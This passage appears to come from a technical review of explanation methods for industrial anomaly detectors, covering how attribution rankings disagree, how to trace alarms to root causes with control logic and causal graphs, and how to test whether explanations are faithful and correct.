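Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. On criminal defendant data with only seven variables, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the variables in partly opposite order for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top words. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on the importance of image regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Disagreement seemed to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model, so methods may often disagree on windows of plant data with thousands of readings.

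Participants in a second study saw conflicting explanations and were asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Methods can disagree even when each calculation is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference and the way a method represents a missing variable, and describes the question of which explanation is correct as usually ill-posed. In the ensemble of Fung and colleagues, for example, the saliency map explains the total error, while LEMNA explains only one variable's forecast. An engineer who wants to treat disagreement as a warning should first check that the methods use the same window, explain the same number and share a reference where they need one.

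Agreement between explanation methods does not show that they are correct. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared six kinds of explanation on language tasks, found that in most cases none of them agreed, and concluded that the correlation between two methods does not measure the quality of either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, which lets the engineer control how much they disagree. That would spare operators conflicting lists of sensors, but two methods that agree can still both identify a healthy sensor as the cause.

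The choice of detector also affects the explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 data sets and found that models with identical predictions can produce quite different attributions. The attributions mostly agreed within one kind of model but often differed between kinds, such as trees and linear models. Averaging several explanation methods on one detector does not remove this dependence on the model. A plant that runs two different detectors could compare their explanations of the same alarm.

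### What averaging can and cannot fix

*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) made an early case for averaging, on the grounds that every method's result contains noise and that averages of models have long reduced it. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, proved exactly how much an average gains. For any quality measure based on squared distance:

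error of the average = average error of the methods − average squared distance of the methods from their average

The last term is never negative, so the average is at least as good as a typical member. The gain is larger when the methods differ more.

The three-gauge example illustrates how useful this guarantee is. Gauge A is frozen, so the ideal explanation is (1, 0, 0), with all of the attribution on A. After scaling to sum to 1, the error-ranking scores are (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), and the Shapley values with the average as the reference are (0, 1/2, 1/2).

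| Explanation | Gauge A | Gauge B | Gauge C | Squared distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranking | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.17 |
| Shapley values | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| Average of the two | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.67 |

The two methods have an average error of 0.83. The average explanation has an error 0.17 lower, as the theorem predicts, but it is still much worse than error ranking alone. It also ranks all three gauges equally, so an operator cannot tell where to start, even though one of the two methods had the right answer.

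Decker and colleagues therefore calculate separate weights for each prediction, choosing those that make the explanation most stable or best matched to the model. These weights can do no worse than the best single method on the samples used to calculate them, because giving that method all the weight is one of the options. On one image network, a plain average was less stable than the best single method (0.596 against 0.515, lower is better), while the optimised weights reached 0.424. The calculation needs no labelled faults, which suits a plant. But it optimises stability or agreement with the detector, and neither guarantees that the top variable is the faulty one.

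*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) points out that explanation methods return scores on different scales, so the one with the largest numbers dominates a simple average. It therefore rescales every explanation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before averaging. Opposite signs can also cancel out. If one method gives a pump 0.5 and another gives it −0.5, the average is zero, although both scores mark it as important. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) warns of this effect and uses weights that account for such conflicts. If only the ranking matters, an engineer can average the absolute values.

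Averaging explanation methods does not remove the errors they share. For the gauges, averaging Shapley values with integrated gradients changes nothing, because both methods attribute the alarm to the working gauges when the average is the reference. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) adds that ensembles do not remove the effects of hidden common causes and accidental correlations. If a change in water temperature disturbs two sensors, every method may rank both highly, and no weighting of those rankings would identify the temperature as the cause.

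### A rival that models pairs of variables

*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* takes a different approach from the ensemble. It replaces the linear model of LIME with a factorization machine, which also has a term for every pair of variables:

output ≈ b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Here wᵢ is the separate effect of variable i, and vᵢ is a list of ten numbers that describes how it interacts with the other variables. The strength of the interaction between variables i and j, ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of their lists. With 51 variables, 510 numbers are enough to describe all 1,275 pairs.

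To explain an alarm, the software adds random noise to copies of the window, runs the detector on them and fits the factorization machine to the results. A variable's score is a weighted sum of its separate effect and its interactions. The software calculates the scores at each of the 50 time steps after detection and averages them, in line with the finding that explanations improve shortly after the alarm. These are the results with an LSTM detector and equal weights for separate effects and interactions:

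| Method | SWaT, all attacks: AvgRank | Top 5 | SWaT, several variables: AvgRank | Top 5 | WADI, one variable: AvgRank | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization machine | 0.341 | 18% | 0.154 | 35% | 0.123 | 74% |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 21% | 0.189 | 35% | 0.154 | 72% |
| LEMNA | 0.302 | 20% | 0.201 | 30% | 0.117 | 72% |
| LIME | 0.359 | 10% | 0.171 | 25% | 0.366 | 1% |

The factorization machine did best on SWaT attacks that involved several variables, with an AvgRank about 20% lower than those of SHAP and LEMNA, but the detector had caught only eight such attacks. Over all SWaT attacks, the factorization machine did worse than SHAP and LEMNA, and none of the methods did well, since a random ranking would already put the right variable in the top five 10% of the time. On WADI, the factorization machine was close to LEMNA.

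In this test every method did better on events with several variables than on SWaT events in general, whereas Fung and colleagues found such events harder. The difference may come from the simulated single-variable events in their data, or from the small number of attacks in this test. The test also leaves out error ranking and the weighted ensemble, so it does not show that modelling pairs of variables improves on either. In the larger study, error ranking did better than SHAP and LEMNA at the moment of detection.

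## Getting from the ranked sensors to the cause

In a plant under automatic control, the variable with the largest attribution often belongs to a healthy machine that reacted to the fault. Sipple and Youssef describe such a case in a ventilation unit that heats an office by blowing fresh air over a hot-water coil. A valve sets the flow of water, and a damper sets the flow of air.

At 11:40 the supply water turned colder and the anomaly score began to rise. By 11:54 about 74% of the attribution went to the heating valve, which was fully open, compared with half open in the reference state. The valve was working properly and had opened to compensate for the colder water. Around 12:00 the room began to cool and the unit increased its airflow. At 12:24 the valve had 43% of the attribution and the airflow 41%, so a technician would have had two working components to inspect and no indication that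 the water was the cause.

Sipple and Youssef conclude from this that the diagnosis stays ambiguous when there are too few independent measurements, since a detector that doesn't receive the water temperature cannot rank it. They also conclude that the earliest attributions deserve the most attention, because the effects of a fault spread.

They also compared attributions with the repair records of 53 real units and counted 51 successes. An attribution succeeded if it included at least one variable associated with the repaired part. For a failed damper, for example, either the airflow measurement or its setpoint was enough. In the two unsuccessful cases, the repair came long after the fault began. The result shows that attributions usually lead to the right part of a small unit with few signals, but it is weaker evidence that the top variable is the cause.

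### How a controller moves a fault

A controller compares a reading with its target and moves an actuator until the two agree. Suppose a controller heats a room by adjusting a hot-water valve, and the heat delivered is proportional to the valve opening times the temperature difference between the water and the air. With water 40 degrees warmer than the air, a half-open valve delivers 0.5 × 40 = 20 units. If the difference falls to 20 degrees, a fully open valve still delivers 20 units, so the room stays on target and the whole deviation appears in the valve position. The room cools only if the difference falls below 20 degrees, because the valve cannot open any further.

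A biased sensor inside the loop is harder to find, because the controller moves the plant until the wrong reading looks right:

| Fault | Room temperature reading | Valve | Air leaving the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply water too cold | on target | opens further | as warm as before |
| Room sensor reads 2 degrees too low | on target | opens further | warmer |
| Valve sticks half open on a cold day | below target | command rises, position does not | as warm as before |

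The room reading and the valve alone are not enough to tell the first two faults apart. In the second, the broken sensor has the most normal reading, so a ranking by deviation would put it last. The third is visible only if the plant records the valve's position as well as its command. Tao, Huang and Xiao (2026) make the same point about industrial data in general in *MATERO-RCA*, that a delayed response can look normal by itself and still be wrong for the command that preceded it.

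Some software identifies the cause directly from the ranking. The district-heating system of Roelofs and colleagues reports the top three variables as candidate root causes. *TeVAE* (2024) describes a rule that picks the variable with the highest score at the first flagged time step. Side effects have had less time to spread at that step than at later ones, but a controller may have been compensating for the fault long before the total score passed the threshold.

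### Using the plant diagram

A plant diagram supplies what the ranking lacks, namely the direction in which effects travel. The simplest way to use it is to lower the score of any variable whose upstream neighbours are also abnormal. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Causality Help in Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection?*, give a formula for this:

rᵢ = zᵢ − 0.7 × Σ max(0, z_p − 1) × (share of p among the links into i)

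Here zᵢ is the variable's own anomaly score, and the sum runs over its direct causes p. A cause with a score below 1 is too close to normal to explain an anomaly.

To see how this works, take a simplified heating loop in which all signals are deviations from normal, in standard deviations. The room's deviation equals the water's plus the valve's one minute earlier. The controller changes the valve each minute by minus half the room's last deviation. At minute 1, the water drops by 2 and stays there:

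| Minute | Water | Room | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | 2.5 |

At minute 3, the water and the room tie at a score of 2. The formula leaves the water at 2 and lowers the room to 1.65 and the valve to 0.3, so the cause comes first. At minute 5, the valve leads with 2.5. Its only direct cause is the room temperature, which the controller has just brought back to normal, so the formula discounts nothing and the valve stays first. A diagram can therefore fail late in an event even if every arrow in it is correct. (Zhang and colleagues measured how well their model detects anomalies, not how often this formula finds the cause.)

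Another approach is to test whether a causal link has changed. *Root Cause Identification for Collective Anomalies in Time Series* (2023) starts from a known causal graph and, for each link, fits the same regression ten times on stretches of normal data and once on the anomalous data. A statistical test then shows whether the coefficient from the anomalous data is an outlier compared with the other ten. In the heating example, when the water is only 20 degrees warmer than the air, each step of valve opening has half its usual effect. The test could then flag the link between the valve and the heated air, which is close to the real fault.

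Tao and colleagues object that this method and a related one consider only variables that already look abnormal, so they can exclude the cause before the analysis starts. The biased room sensor is such a case. Their own method considers every variable upstream of an active alarm in the graph and searches for the smallest set of variables whose correction would clear the alarms and restore the normal relations.

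The search tests two explanations for each candidate. If only the recorded signal is wrong, the software corrects that signal alone. If the change was physical, the software may also correct the downstream variables that responded normally to it. For example, if an outlet valve opens by mistake, the software may correct the outflow and the tank level along with the valve. A correction method without a graph would have to count these as three separate changes.

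### Learning the graph from normal data

When nobody has a usable diagram, software can try to learn one from recordings, usually by testing for Granger causality. *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines one variable as causing another if its past values improve predictions of the other compared with using only the other's own past. Zhang and colleagues test this by predicting each variable from the last five readings of all variables, then leaving one variable out and measuring how much the error grows. For 51 variables, this takes 2,550 tests.

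On simulated data with 20 variables, the test recovered the true links almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.998, against 0.513 for a simpler method based on delayed correlations. But the score fell from 0.997 to 0.487 when the software looked back only three steps and the longest real delay was five. On one real data set with 25 signals, 486 of 600 possible links came out as significant. With so many links, the graph cannot be used to rule out any variable as a reaction to another.

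Good detection does not show that the graph is right either. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every true link in the simulated system with a false one, the model still kept 61% of its advantage over a model without a graph. A more direct check is to learn the graph from ten random halves of the data and see which links reappear. Links reappeared in 99% of cases on the simulated systems and in 79% on the real data set with 486 links.

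Control loops cause a further problem. Suppose the plant doesn't record the water temperature and the controller compensates well for changes in it. In normal operation, the valve then moves a lot while the room temperature hardly changes. A model trained on these two signals can learn that the valve has almost no effect on the room, even though the valve is the main thing keeping it warm.

### The first unexplained disturbance

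A more precise way to separate cause from reaction uses the same outside shocks that one counterfactual method corrects, the part of each reading that a model cannot predict from the past:

reading of variable j = f_j(past readings of all variables) + u_j

Here u_j is that unpredicted part, the variable's own disturbance. *On Root Cause Localization and Anomaly Mitigation through Causal Inference* (2022) gives the resulting rule that an abnormal variable whose own disturbance is normal inherited the problem from its causes. The paper treats a disturbance as suspicious if it lies in the lowest or highest 12.5% of its normal range. This flags a quarter of healthy disturbances, or about 13 of 51 variables at any moment.

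*Root Cause Analysis of Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series* (Han, Absar and colleagues, 2025) presents AERCA, a neural network based on this idea. One half of the network learns from normal data how strongly each variable depends on the recent past of every other, then subtracts the predicted part of each reading to obtain the disturbances. The other half rebuilds the readings from those disturbances. Training also pushes the disturbances to be independent of each other, since a shared pattern would mean the network had missed a link. For each new reading, the software calculates how far each disturbance is from its normal average, measured in its normal standard deviations. A large value marks the variable and the moment of the intervention.

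In the heating example, an ideal model of this kind finds a single disturbance, −2 in the water temperature at minute 1. The later changes in the room and the valve follow from the learned relations, so their disturbances are zero throughout, even at minute 5, when the valve has the largest deviation.

### Gradients along a physical graph

*From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) connects the variables of SWaT with undirected links based on the process layout and control logic, so it doesn't have to learn directions. It defines an energy that is low for normal combinations of readings and high for abnormal ones. The energy is a sum of terms for single variables and for connected pairs. A variable's basic score is the size of the energy's derivative with respect to that variable. For pumps and valves that are only on or off, the software instead uses the difference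 in energy between the two states. This avoids a problem with saliency maps, which rely on small changes that are meaningless for such devices.

If three gauges read 0, 3 and 3, and each pair adds its squared difference to the score, the derivatives are −12, 6 and 6, so the frozen gauge, which reads 0, ranks first. With only two gauges, the derivatives are equal in size and don't show which gauge is frozen. In a graph without arrows, a broken link raises the scores of both sensors it connects, and other links are needed to tell which one is at fault. Evangelatos and colleagues state that their graph does not establish cause and effect, and that the direction has to come from the control logic and the order of events.

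In their worked example, an attacker holds a tank's level reading at a low value, so the filling pump keeps running, the outlet valve stays shut and the tank overflows. They report that the scores match this chain of events. But a low level, a running pump and a shut valve are a normal combination at any one moment. The sign of the attack is that the level reading doesn't rise while water flows in, and the method does not yet model changes over time.

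On SWaT, the share of correct variables at the top of the ranking rose from low to perfect as the team included more of the plant's signals, but a second measure, which covers the whole ranking, fell. The test compared the method only with GNNExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks, whose top choice was almost never right. The labels also cover the sensors and actuators "affected" during each attack, which may include some that only reacted. The results therefore don't show that the method separates causes from reactions better than a plain error ranking does.

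### What the reported figures measure

Mishra and colleagues tested four causal methods alongside their conditional attribution in April 2026. Besides SWaT, they used MSDS, a data set from a distributed computing system with ten metrics:

| Method | SWaT, top-3 recall | SWaT, top-10 recall | MSDS, top-3 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.059 | 0.196 | 0.300 |
| ε-Diagnosis | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.266 |
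| RCD | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.573 |
| CIRCA | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.860 |
| AERCA | 0.290 | 0.455 | 0.908 |
| Conditional attribution, VAE | 0.537 | 0.694 | 0.948 |

RCD looks for variables whose behaviour depends on whether a failure is under way, and CIRCA looks for variables that depart from the values predicted from their causes. Both come from research on online services, and both did much better on the computing data than on SWaT, where neither placed a manipulated variable in the top five. AERCA did about five times better than chance but missed most of the manipulated variables. Some of the scores (0.125, 0.375 and 0.300) are exact multiples of an eighth or a tenth, which would fit an average over only eight or ten events. If so, one more hit would change them by about a tenth.

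*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, October 2025) reports much higher figures. Its method learns a causal graph of the plant and an equation for each variable given its causes. For each alarm, it calculates how much the overall anomaly index would change if one variable took its normal value. The software limits each variable to ten candidate causes, removes links that other variables explain away, and sets the direction of the rest using time, physics and control logic. For SWaT it found 127 links, and about 91% of those the team could check agreed with known physical relations.

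The paper's figure of 94.3% attribution accuracy comes from a single incident, a coordinated attack on several stages of SWaT, where the best competing method reached 67.8%. Over all three of its data sets, the method ranked the right cause first in 78.4% of cases and in the top three in 91.3%. On SWaT, its accuracy was 89.4% for the 18 single-point attacks but 68.1% for six stealthy attacks that altered sensors slowly.

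The 91.3% is also not comparable with AERCA's 0.290, because the data sets and measures differ. When an attack manipulates several variables, top-3 recall gives partial credit for finding some of them, whereas top-3 accuracy usually counts finding one as a full success. Homaei and colleagues evaluate the causes of detected anomalies, while Mishra and colleagues average over all anomalous windows. The results for SHAP, which both papers tested, show the problem most clearly. SHAP placed the right variable in the top three in 68.7% of cases for Homaei and colleagues, but Kernel SHAP's recall for Mishra and colleagues was 0.055. That gap is larger than the gap between any two methods in Homaei and colleagues' comparison, or in Mishra and colleagues' tests on SWaT. Ranking the causal twin against AERCA would require running both on the same attacks with the same labels.

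### When an assumption fails

Han and colleagues list two assumptions behind Granger causality: the data include every variable that influences the others, and no effect is immediate. Suppose the plant in the heating example breaks the first assumption by not recording the water temperature. If the model has still learned the valve's effect correctly, the room shows an unexplained disturbance of −2 at every minute from minute 2 onwards. The software then names the room temperature as the cause, including at minute 5, when the reading is exactly on target. This is wrong but still useful, because the engineer can infer that something unrecorded is cooling the room.

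If the plant records one value every five minutes, the whole event falls between two samples. In the new sample the water is at −2, the room at 0 and the valve at 2.5, and none of this could be predicted from the previous sample. The valve has the largest unexplained change, so the software identifies it as the cause, although it was only reacting. The Tennessee Eastman data have a value every three minutes, and many plant historians store slow signals even less often.

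Another assumption is that effects spread normally from the cause. According to Tao and colleagues, AERCA relies on this, but a forged or broken sensor violates it. On SWaT, the controller responded to the forged level reading, while the real water level differed from it. A model that predicts the flow from the reported level can then fail to account for the flow, even though the flow meter is correct. Han and colleagues warn in a footnote that their method does not fit all attacks.

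The graph also has to stay correct. Homaei and colleagues assume its structure is stable and say that frequent equipment changes may break this assumption. When they applied a graph learned on one plant to another, attribution accuracy was between 66% and 75%, and it could fall to 54% with up to 40% of the sensors missing.

### A procedure for one alarm

An engineer can do much of this reasoning by hand with the ranked list, the plant diagram and the time each variable left its normal range. It is quicker if someone has already listed what feeds each variable and which controller uses it.

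1. Write down the onset and direction of the change for the ten highest-ranked variables. Treat onsets less than two sampling intervals apart as simultaneous.
2. Start with the actuators. If a command follows from the reading that controls it, the actuator reacted, so cross it off and add that reading to the list. If the position doesn't match the command, suspect the actuator.
3. For each remaining sensor, look upstream for a variable that moved earlier and in a direction that would produce this change. If there is one, cross the sensor off.
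4. Wherever an actuator moved, check the sensor that controls it against a second measurement, even if its reading looks normal.
5. Take the earliest variable left as the main candidate. If none is left, or if it depends on something the plant doesn't record, add the unrecorded input.
6. Before repairing anything, work out one further reading that the candidate implies, and check it.

Onset times based on limit crossings can mislead, because a slow drift takes longer to reach its limit. Suppose two signals start drifting together, with a limit of 3 standard deviations. One that drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a minute crosses the limit after 30 minutes, and one that drifts by 1 crosses it after 3. The slow signal may be the cause even though it crossed last. The engineer should therefore check the plotted signals for the point where each began to move, as well as the recorded limit crossings.

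In the ventilation unit, step 2 eliminates the valve and the airflow because the controller was expected to change them. That leaves the room temperature, and the diagram shows the hot-water supply upstream of it. Touching the supply pipe is enough for step 6.

In the SWaT attack, step 2 rules out the pump as the cause because a high level should switch it on, and step 3 rules out the outflow because the pump explains it. That leaves the level reading, whose only upstream cause is the inflow. The tank equation shows whether that inflow could have raised the level so quickly. If it could not, the engineer should check the level sensor and its signal before working on the pump.

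## Testing whether an explanation is right

Tests of explanations have to measure faithfulness and correctness separately. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the detector computed, and correct if it names the part of the plant that failed or was manipulated. In the SWaT attack with the forged level reading, an attribution that ranks the pump first may be perfectly faithful and still send the operator to a working machine.

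### Faithful to the detector, correct about the plant

An explanation that is more faithful to the model can be less faithful to the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared two versions of Shapley values, which correspond to marginal and conditional replacement. On loan applications, they set each applicant's top-ranked variables to their averages one by one and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with the marginal ranking, because that ranking credits only variables that the model uses. They then simulated patients' response to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes and ranked the genes both ways. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it shares credit among correlated genes, including some that the model ignored.

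A detector can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined a detector that compares photographs of manufactured goods with photographs of flawless ones. It found defects well, with an F1 score of 0.92, but an attribution showed that part of its score came from fine detail in the background. When the team switched to a better method of resizing the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the F1 score fell to 0.80 and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The attribution had faithfully marked background pixels that the detector should not have relied on.

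A plant detector could learn a false relation in the same way. If a pump happened to run only when one chemical analyser read high during the week of training data, the detector may learn this as a rule. It then raises an alarm when the pump runs without a high reading, and a faithful explanation names the pump or the analyser, even though both are working.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) measured the problem by subtracting explanation accuracy from detection accuracy. An autoencoder that inspected bottles scored 95.0 out of 100 on detection but only 25.9 on how well the marked pixels matched the real defect. The gap of 69.1 could arise because the detector used the wrong pixels or because the attribution method misreported which ones it used. Deciding between these explanations requires a separate test of faithfulness.

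Some papers still run the two together. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes its explanations as "largely faithful to the detector's decisions" because they match the labelled type of anomaly in 73.8% of cases. That figure measures correctness. The available tests divide up as follows:

| Test | What it checks | Needs events with a known cause |
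|---|---|---|
| Replace the top-ranked variables | faithfulness | no |
| Scramble the model | faithfulness | no |
| Repeat the run | stability | no |
| Inject faults | correctness, for the faults injected | creates them |
| Compare with labelled events | correctness | yes |

### Replacing the top-ranked variables

In the most common test, the software replaces the top-ranked variable with a normal value, runs the detector again and records how far the anomaly score falls. It then replaces the second variable as well, and continues down to the kth. Researchers call the average fall the area over the perturbation curve:

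AOPC = (1/k) × Σ [ original score − score after replacing the top i variables ], for i = 1 to k

A large value means the variables at the top of the list did drive the score. The test also works in reverse, starting with only replacement values and restoring the real readings from the top of the list down.

Replacing almost any input in an abnormal window may lower the score, so the effect of replacing the top-ranked inputs should be compared with that of replacing others. *NVExplain* (2026), a method for explaining forecasts, passes only if replacing the top-ranked inputs changes the forecast by a set minimum and by clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked inputs does. In *NLLog* (2026), which looks for anomalies in computer logs, restoring the top-ranked sentence of a log did better than restoring a random one by 0.029 on one data set, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.013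 to 0.046.

Even with these controls, the test result depends on the replacement value. In the earlier example, the readings are (0, 3, 3) because gauge A has frozen while the tank stands at 3. Shapley values with the average as the reference rank B and C first and give A zero. Suppose the test also replaces readings with the average, which is 0 for each gauge. Replacing B gives (0, 0, 3), which still scores 6. Replacing C as well gives (0, 0, 0), which scores zero, so the alarm clears and the wrong explanation passes. The correct explanation, which ranks A first, does badly because A already reads its average and replacing it changes nothing.

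| Replacement value | Falls in score, correct ranking (A, B, C) | Falls in score, wrong ranking (B, C, A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the average | 0, 0, 6 (AOPC 2) | 0, 6, 6 (AOPC 4) |
| 3, the real level | 6, 6, 6 (AOPC 6) | 0, 0, 6 (AOPC 2) |

The controls do not reveal the error. With the average as the replacement value, the wrong ranking does better than its reverse. It also does better than a random choice, because only one of the three possible pairs of gauges clears the alarm. The explanation and the test both assume that the tank should be at its average level.

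Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved that linear models have the same problem. If the test replaces inputs with zero, integrated gradients and three other methods achieve the best possible result. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1, the best methods are the saliency map and SmoothGrad. Suppose a model computes 2 × flow + 1 × pressure, the flow is 1 and the pressure is 3. Setting flow to zero changes the output by 2 and setting pressure to zero changes it by 3, so pressure should rank first. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by an average of 1 for flow and 0.5 for pressure, so flow should rank first.

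The team also ranked more than 15 attribution methods on an image network, and the ranking changed with the replacement value. The reverse test gave a more consistent ranking, but 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data. No replacement value they tried both removed the information and left a realistic image.

Removing the variable and retraining the detector avoids having to choose a replacement value. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) replaces parts of a recorded curve with a fixed value such as zero, but cites a proposal to retrain. Retraining works for the gauges. Without A, the other two agree and the score is zero, while without B the remaining readings (0, 3) still score 4.5. But a plant with 51 variables would need 51 extra detectors. A retrained detector also shows what information a variable carries, which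 may differ from how the original detector used it.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared replacement tests with a test in which the right answer was known. They hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a shift in level, at a random place in artificial series of 150 time steps, and trained networks to tell two classes of pattern apart. They then scored three attribution methods twice, once by replacing time steps with zero or noise and once by how well the attributions located the pattern. The two scores were only weakly correlated, and they often disagreed about which class had the better explanations. In seven of eight data sets, the methods were better at locating the stronger or longer pattern. A plant should therefore report results separately for each kind of fault, because an average can hide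 that the explanations fail for one kind.

### A test on machine sound

In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (January 2026), Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues proposed a replacement value that comes from the detector itself. They used 7,562 ten-second recordings of an industrial wood planer, in which the anomalies are broken, stuck or unevenly thick boards. They trained two autoencoders on normal recordings, a standard one and a masked one that learned to fill in hidden patches of the sound. Six attribution methods marked the moments responsible for a high reconstruction error.

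To test a method, the software replaces the marked moments with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, keeps the rest of the recording and runs the model again:

faithfulness = 1 − (error of the altered recording) / (error of the original recording)

Negative values count as zero. If the marked moments are irrelevant, the error hardly changes and the result is close to zero. To test correctness, experts marked the audible fault in 46 recordings, and the team used an F-score to measure how well the explanation's marked moments overlapped with the experts' marks.

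The masked autoencoder gave better explanations on both tests, although it detected slightly fewer anomalies. Its saliency map had the best overlap with the experts' marks (0.63, against 0.55 for the best method on the standard model). Its error map, which shows where the reconstruction error is largest, had the highest faithfulness.

The error map had an advantage in this test because it marks the moments where the sound differs most from the reconstruction, and the test replaces those same moments with the reconstruction. In one of the two versions of the test, the software replaced only seconds that overlapped with the experts' marks, so that measure of faithfulness depends partly on their labels.

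The small models illustrate the effect of the shared reference. For the three gauges, the reconstruction is (2, 2, 2). Replacing A gives a faithfulness of 0.89, while replacing B or C gives 0.22, so the test correctly favors A. In Alcala and Qin's example, where smearing always ranks two healthy variables above the faulty one, the test gives 0.69 for either healthy variable and 0.21 for the faulty one. These scores accurately describe how the detector responds, but they would reinforce an operator's belief that the wrong sensor is faulty.

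### Scrambling the model

An explanation that stays the same when the model changes cannot be describing the model. Picard and colleagues describe the original test for this, in which researchers gradually replaced an image network's weights with random numbers and separately trained a network on random labels. The test showed that some attribution methods depended only on the image.

An engineer can do the first part on a copy of a plant's detector by explaining the same alarms before and after and comparing the rankings with a rank correlation. The second part needs a change, because a detector that learns from normal data has no labels to randomise. The engineer can instead shuffle each variable's recording in time, separately from the others, and train a second detector on the shuffled data, so that it cannot learn any relation between variables.

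The shuffled detector predicts an average reading for every gauge, so its errors for (0, 3, 3) are 0, 9 and 9, compared with 4, 1 and 1 from the original. Gauge A drops from first place to last, so ranking by error passes the check. Ranking by distance from average fails because it doesn't use the model and gives the same list with both detectors. That ranking may still identify the right sensor, as it often did in simulations of sensor faults. The check should also use faults of moderate size. A gauge that reads 30 standard deviations too high has the largest error under almost any model, so even a good method would rank it first with both detectors.

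### Repeating the run

An engineer can explain the same alarm several times to measure sampling noise, and can also retrain the detector from a different random start to see how much a ranking depends on one particular detector. Elrashid and colleagues did this five times to measure detection performance. The standard autoencoder's AUC, the chance that it scores a random anomaly above a random normal recording, averaged 0.885 with a standard deviation of 0.032, compared with 0.916 in the single run they reported first.

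If an attribution method ranks different sensors highest for two equally accurate detectors, either the detectors work differently or the method is unreliable. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) offers a way to tell which, using a group of models that perform about equally well (a Rashomon set). For each pair of models whose attributions disagree about the top variable, the test alters both variables and checks whether each model reacts more to its own top variable. If so, the disagreement reflects a real difference between the models.

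### Injecting known faults

Engineers can add a simulated fault to a stretch of normal data and check whether the explanation finds it, as Mishra and colleagues did on the blast furnace. They simulated a lost signal by setting the readings to zero. If the software has already standardised the readings, zero is the average, and a variable stuck there is as hard to find as gauge A.

Editing a signal in a recording leaves the others unchanged, but in a running plant the controller would respond and disturb healthy variables too. The results can therefore reverse, as they did for error ranking, which performed worse than other methods on the edited windows of Fung and colleagues but best at the moment of detection.

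A simulator that includes the controls gives a more realistic test, and so does a staged fault in the plant. For example, a technician could add a small offset to a sensor that has a duplicate during planned maintenance.

### What ranking measures miss

With labelled events, the usual measures are top-k recall and AvgRank. Both depend only on the order of the variables, not on how much of the total attribution the right variable received. Mishra and colleagues report that share for each SWaT attack. With their VAE variant, top-3 recall is 1 for both attack 28 and attack 41, but the manipulated pump in attack 28 received 9.3% of the total attribution, while the manipulated level sensor in attack 41 received 94.6%.

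Their confidence-weighted score takes the shares into account:

share of variable j = |φⱼ| / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φ_d|)

score = (sum of the shares of the responsible variables in the top k) / (number of responsible variables)

Here φⱼ is the attribution of variable j. For the top three variables on SWaT, Kernel SHAP scored 0.004, ShaTS 0.122, and the two conditional variants 0.245 (VAE) and 0.243 (UMAP). The UMAP variant has lower recall than the VAE variant, although they scored almost the same on this measure.

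The published values need some caution, because at least some of them cannot come from the formula as printed. When an attack manipulates two variables, the score cannot exceed 0.5, because the shares add up to at most 1. Yet the reported score for attack 38, which has two responsible sensors, is 0.688.

The score is also zero for every explanation that misses the cause, whether it spreads the attribution evenly or gives 90% of it to a healthy pump. The second error is worse for an operator, who has good reason to trust such a clear result. A plant can track this error by recording the largest share of the attribution that any healthy variable received in each event.

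The temporal score combines E, which measures how early a responsible variable enters the top k, and A, the share of the event for which one is there. Its general form has a weight β:

score = (1 + β²) × E × A / (β² × E + A)

Setting β to 1 gives the plain harmonic mean. Mishra and colleagues state that a β above 1 favours early identification, but the formula does the reverse. If E is 0.9 and A is 0.6, the score is 0.72 with β = 1, 0.64 with β = 2 and 0.82 with β = 0.5. A β below 1 therefore suits an engineer who cares most about speed.

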